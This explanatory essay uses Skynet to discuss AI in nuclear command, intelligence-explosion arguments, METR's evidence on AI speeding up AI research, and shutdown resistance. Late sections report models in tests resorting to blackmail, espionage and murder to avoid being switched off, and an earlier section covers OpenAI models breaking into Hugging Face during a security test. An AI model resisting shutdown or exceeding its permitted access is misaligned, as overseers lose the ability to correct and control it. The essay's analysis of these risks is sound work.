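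Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have grounds to doubt it, makes this more likely. Field describes a study in which pilots said they wouldn't trust an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they reported supporting evidence that hadn't existed. If trained pilots do this, a frightened president might too.

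Two false alarms show that a real check on a warning system needs information or reasoning from outside that system. In November 1979 someone mistakenly fed a test scenario of a Soviet attack into an American warning system, and officers discovered the error by consulting a separate set of radars. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real surprise attack would involve far more missiles.

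Klare writes that machines are incapable of such doubts. That is too strong, since a programmer could tell a computer to distrust a warning of an attack by five missiles. It is harder to prepare the computer for errors that nobody has foreseen, and there are no real nuclear attacks from which it could learn to tell an attack from a false alarm.

Under the Senate's ban, a human could still approve a launch in form only, because the ban covers the decision to launch but not the warning or advice that leads to it. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The 2022 policy also covers actions critical to "informing" the president, but it doesn't specify what the human in the loop has to check. Shanahan would at least require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also warns against the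 opposite mistake of dismissing a machine's correct output because people prefer their instincts.

Even so, a ban would be worth having, because it would stop anyone from building a system that could launch through a fault alone. McGuire argues that the United States would give up little, since the American president already has a few minutes to decide.

### Is Skynet a useful comparison?

The comparison with Skynet holds best for the way people might give up control in stages. Klare described how this could spread from conventional to nuclear command, and Neuman gave a motive when he said that without AI "we're going to lose". Time pressure is another motive, though the Terminator never mentions it.

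No nuclear state is known to have given an AI the decision to launch. Shanahan went further in 2025, saying there was no evidence that any of them intended to put AI directly into nuclear command and control. That is hard to reconcile with the plans American officers described that year, unless he meant only the formal steps of a decision.

The comparison is weakest on how the war would start. Skynet attacks deliberately, whereas most of these analysts are more afraid that a machine will make a mistake and people will believe it. Klare imagines a "flash war" in which each side's computers, which need not be self-aware or hostile, misread the other's precautions as preparations for an attack and respond with precautions of their own.

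Loss of control does get some attention in the debate. Shanahan never mentions Skynet, but he comes closer to describing it than the other writers do. He warns that AI agents, which can act without step-by-step instructions, may become hard to predict or restrain, and in a note he considers whether they might pursue objectives contrary to the limits people set.

The film can also make it too easy for generals to reassure people. Cotton could truthfully say that he had no *WarGames* computer at his headquarters, and any general could say the same of Skynet. It would be better to ask them how a president would find out, within six minutes, that a computer was wrong.

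## Learning at a geometric rate: the speech as shorthand for an intelligence explosion

Outside the nuclear debate, "Skynet" usually means a computer that keeps getting smarter until nobody can control it. People who use the name this way rely on two lines of the speech, the one about learning "at a geometric rate" and the one giving the minute Skynet becomes self-aware.

### Jokes, countdowns and "Skynet Day"

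The exact time lends itself to jokes, which fans still make on August 29. Later Terminator stories gave other dates. In April 2011, a countdown clock ran toward Skynet becoming self-aware at 8:11 p.m. on Tuesday the 19th, a date from the television series *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles*.

"Skynet Day", July 22, 2026, was less of a joke. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press report on the Hugging Face break-in, quoted the speech. The break-in happened during a cybersecurity test of two OpenAI models.

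Kellman and Bahr say that Skynet itself is not imminent. The models controlled no weapons, and nobody was trying to switch them off. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that the models were only looking for a way to solve the test, and that the real failure was OpenAI's security.

The two articles disagree about learning. Kellman and Bahr describe an AI "learning and acting in ways its creators did not anticipate". Riemer and Peter reply, in effect, that it learned nothing. Training sets the numbers inside a language model, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. They are right, so "learn at a geometric rate" is a poor description of what happened.

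Kellman and Bahr's retelling also leaves out the attempt to pull the plug and goes straight from self-awareness to the attack. Most people probably remember the speech this way, and the omission makes self-awareness look like the cause of the war.

### Good's argument

On July 25 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word in 1993 as a name for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and progress becomes too fast for people to predict. Vinge quoted an older argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking.

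Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine is far better than any person at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind.

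Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He had been more openly worried a few years earlier, when he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that the explosion might end in a utopia or in the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people.

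The Terminator mentions only learning. A program can learn to play Go better than anyone alive without becoming able to design another program. The speech describes Good's intelligence explosion only if the listener assumes that Skynet used what it learned to get better at learning.

Good's argument has a gap too, at the fourth step. Each machine may be better than the last, but he doesn't show by how much. Suppose the first new design is 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on. An endless series of these designs would improve on the original by only about 21 percent. Whether there is an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written about the risk since the early 2000s, treats this as a question about the returns a system gets when it reinvests its intelligence in gaining more, and he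 calls it an open problem.

### What 25 days of geometric growth can do

A quantity grows geometrically if it is multiplied by the same factor in every period. After n periods it is

x(n) = x(0) · r^n

where r is the factor. Exponential growth is the same thing measured continuously, so people who misquote the line as "exponential rate" do no harm to the mathematics.

The speech doesn't specify what is growing or its rate of growth, but it does give a period of 25 days, from August 4 to August 29. If Skynet's ability doubled every day, it would grow by a factor of 2^25, or about 33.6 million, in that time. But a bank account that pays 2 percent a year also grows geometrically, and it would grow by only about 0.14 percent in 25 days.

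For a real figure, the nearest thing is an estimate of how quickly AI methods are becoming more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single capability score, C, for each of 179 models. They then related the score to F, the amount of computation used to train the model:

C = k · log F + b

Here b rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give a factor of about six a year, or only about 1.13 in 25 days. The estimate is very uncertain because k comes from just three families of models. The possible range is 1 to 50 times a year, and even 50 times a year is a factor of only about 1.3 in 25 days.

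In the formula, the score depends on the logarithm of computation, so geometric growth in efficiency raises the score only at a steady rate. Twenty-five daily doublings would multiply efficiency by 33.5 million but add only about 2.9 points to the score, roughly five times the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the formula held so far outside its data, that would be a huge advance in under a month, though smaller than the multiplier suggests.

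An intelligence explosion needs growth that feeds on itself. Suppose the first doubling takes 12.5 days, the second 6.25 days, and each later one half as long as the one before. The times add up to 25 days, however many doublings there are, so by day 25 the quantity has passed every limit. A smooth curve with the same doubling times is

x(t) = x(0) · 25 / (25 − t)

with t in days.

| Day | Doubling every day | Sixfold growth a year | Each doubling takes half as long |
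|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 times | 1.05 times | 1.7 times |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 1.10 times | 5 times |
| 25 | about 33.5 million times | 1.13 times | no limit |

For most of the 25 days, the self-feeding curve grows slowly. One minute before the end it has grown 36,000-fold, and it overtakes daily doubling only in the last tenth of a second. Nothing real can grow without limit, so some shortage of chips, electricity or ideas would have to interrupt it. But the equation does set a specific moment, the end of the 25 days, when the curve would become infinite.

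Geometric growth alone doesn't explain why Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m., because its ability would grow by the same factor each day. A threshold might explain the timing if self-awareness appeared at a definite level of ability, but nobody knows of such a level.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Riemer and Peter object that today's AI can't improve itself, because people start every training run and every improvement to the software around a model. This is a good objection to the idea that a single machine could rewrite itself overnight, but it is weaker against slower feedback, in which each model helps a company's staff build the next one.

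There is now some evidence of this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The main source is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal test scores and computing data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

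The size of the speedup is uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

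METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but had no decisive evidence for AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Some put the speed-up as high as 12 times in informal polls on the company's chat system, but METR gave those answers little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people are bad at judging such things.

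Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR adds that much of the redacted material could be read in more than one way.

The finding also covers a narrower kind of progress than some headlines suggested. The Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but its summary leaves out the words "well-specified tasks". AI companies can train a model by trial and error on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but choosing what to research next is harder to check. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's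 staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This weakness could limit the feedback. If AI did 80 percent of the research work instantly and people did the other 20 percent at their old speed, research would go only five times faster. An intelligence explosion would require AI to take over the remaining 20 percent too, or people to find that research could proceed without that work.

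Some readers think an intelligence explosion is close. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It calls it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the early warning threshold and agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

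In an intelligence explosion, earlier increases in the pace of growth would keep causing further increases, so a doubled pace doesn't prove that one has begun. Doubling the pace of sixfold yearly growth gives 36-fold yearly growth, or a factor of about 1.28 in 25 days, which is faster but still geometric.

Ho and colleagues found a similar, earlier jump in about April 2024, when progress across the leading models sped up by a factor of 1.95. They think reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, probably explain much of the faster progress that followed. METR's baseline starts around the time of that jump, so the pace may have nearly doubled twice in under three years. That pattern would fit either the early stages of an explosion or two separate advances. Mowshowitz's worry is still reasonable, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration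 over the next year. The test is whether AI causes the pace to rise again.

### Does Skynet need to be self-aware?

In the full speech, self-awareness matters mainly because it frightens people into trying to switch Skynet off. Any other reason for switching it off would have worked equally well for the plot.

Many researchers think a real system could resist being switched off without being conscious. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, including staying in operation, because a system that is off can't pursue its goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to protect itself even though it has no fear of death.

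The argument does assume that the system knows it has an off switch and can work out what will happen if someone uses it. One could call this self-awareness, but only in the sense that a navigation app is aware of the car's location, which doesn't require any inner experience.

Applied to Skynet, the argument explains why a computer tasked with defending the United States might fight back, since it can't defend anything once it is off. It doesn't explain the nuclear war very well, because the war destroys the country Skynet is meant to defend. Skynet must have had some other goal when it started the war, and the Terminator doesn't say what it was.

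Russell and his colleagues have also proposed a solution. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth minus 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average. If the machine waits, and the owner allows a good plan and stops a bad one, the average rises to 6. A machine that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. It loses that reason if it is certain that it is right or if it doubts the owner's judgment, which makes panicking operators a hard case for this solution.

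Experiments give the worry some support. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Stone (*Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, 2025) that AI models show a sense of self-preservation in many tests. In scenarios set up by researchers, they have turned to blackmail, corporate espionage and even murder to avoid being switched off. Bengio says an AI doesn't have to be self-aware to threaten humanity's existence. Flatley (*Stuxnet Versus Skynet*, 2026) similarly suggests that a more powerful version of the computer worm that attacked Iran in 2010 might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

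The science fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that the danger is real. He told Stone that people who expect AI to turn on humanity are attributing to it the ruthlessness of Silicon Valley founders. That may explain why the idea appeals to people in the technology industry, but it doesn't answer Omohundro's argument, which requires only that an AI has a goal and can be switched off.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, raises the possibility that models are playing a part in these tests, because they learn from text that includes many stories about rogue AI. She asks what difference that would make to the people affected. It would make little difference to them, but the cause matters to anyone trying to prevent the behavior. Developers could change the training text if the stories are to blame, but if Omohundro is right, the behavior could come back with any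 ambitious goal.

### Can a film be evidence?

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that people who heard him talk about advanced AI often asked whether he meant something like the Terminator films. He argued that screenwriters choose events because they make a good story, so an event in a film is no evidence that it is likely in reality. He also thought films were a harmful starting point, because people then argue about how far reality will differ from the film instead of looking at the question afresh.

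Detail makes the problem worse. A story with dates and causes feels more believable than a vague one, although every added detail is another way for it to be wrong. If each of five events has an even chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole sequence has about a 3 percent chance. That is a good reason not to expect the events of the speech in that order, but it doesn't mean we are safe, because a disaster could happen in many other ways.

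People usually defend such stories by saying they can make a sound argument easier to grasp. Russell's coffee robot is also fictional, and nobody objects to it, because the reasoning holds without the robot. The reasoning for why Skynet would fight back when people try to unplug it also holds without the story. But nothing in the speech explains how Skynet could learn enough to become self-aware in 25 days.

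A film can also give people a name for a problem they need to discuss, even if it isn't a forecast. Kellman and Bahr recall that in 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". He meant that machines might be able to make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules.

There is a little evidence about whether such films change minds. In a survey experiment on "killer robots" published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. That doesn't show that the films changed anyone's opinion, because people who already feared such weapons may have been more interested in watching films about them.
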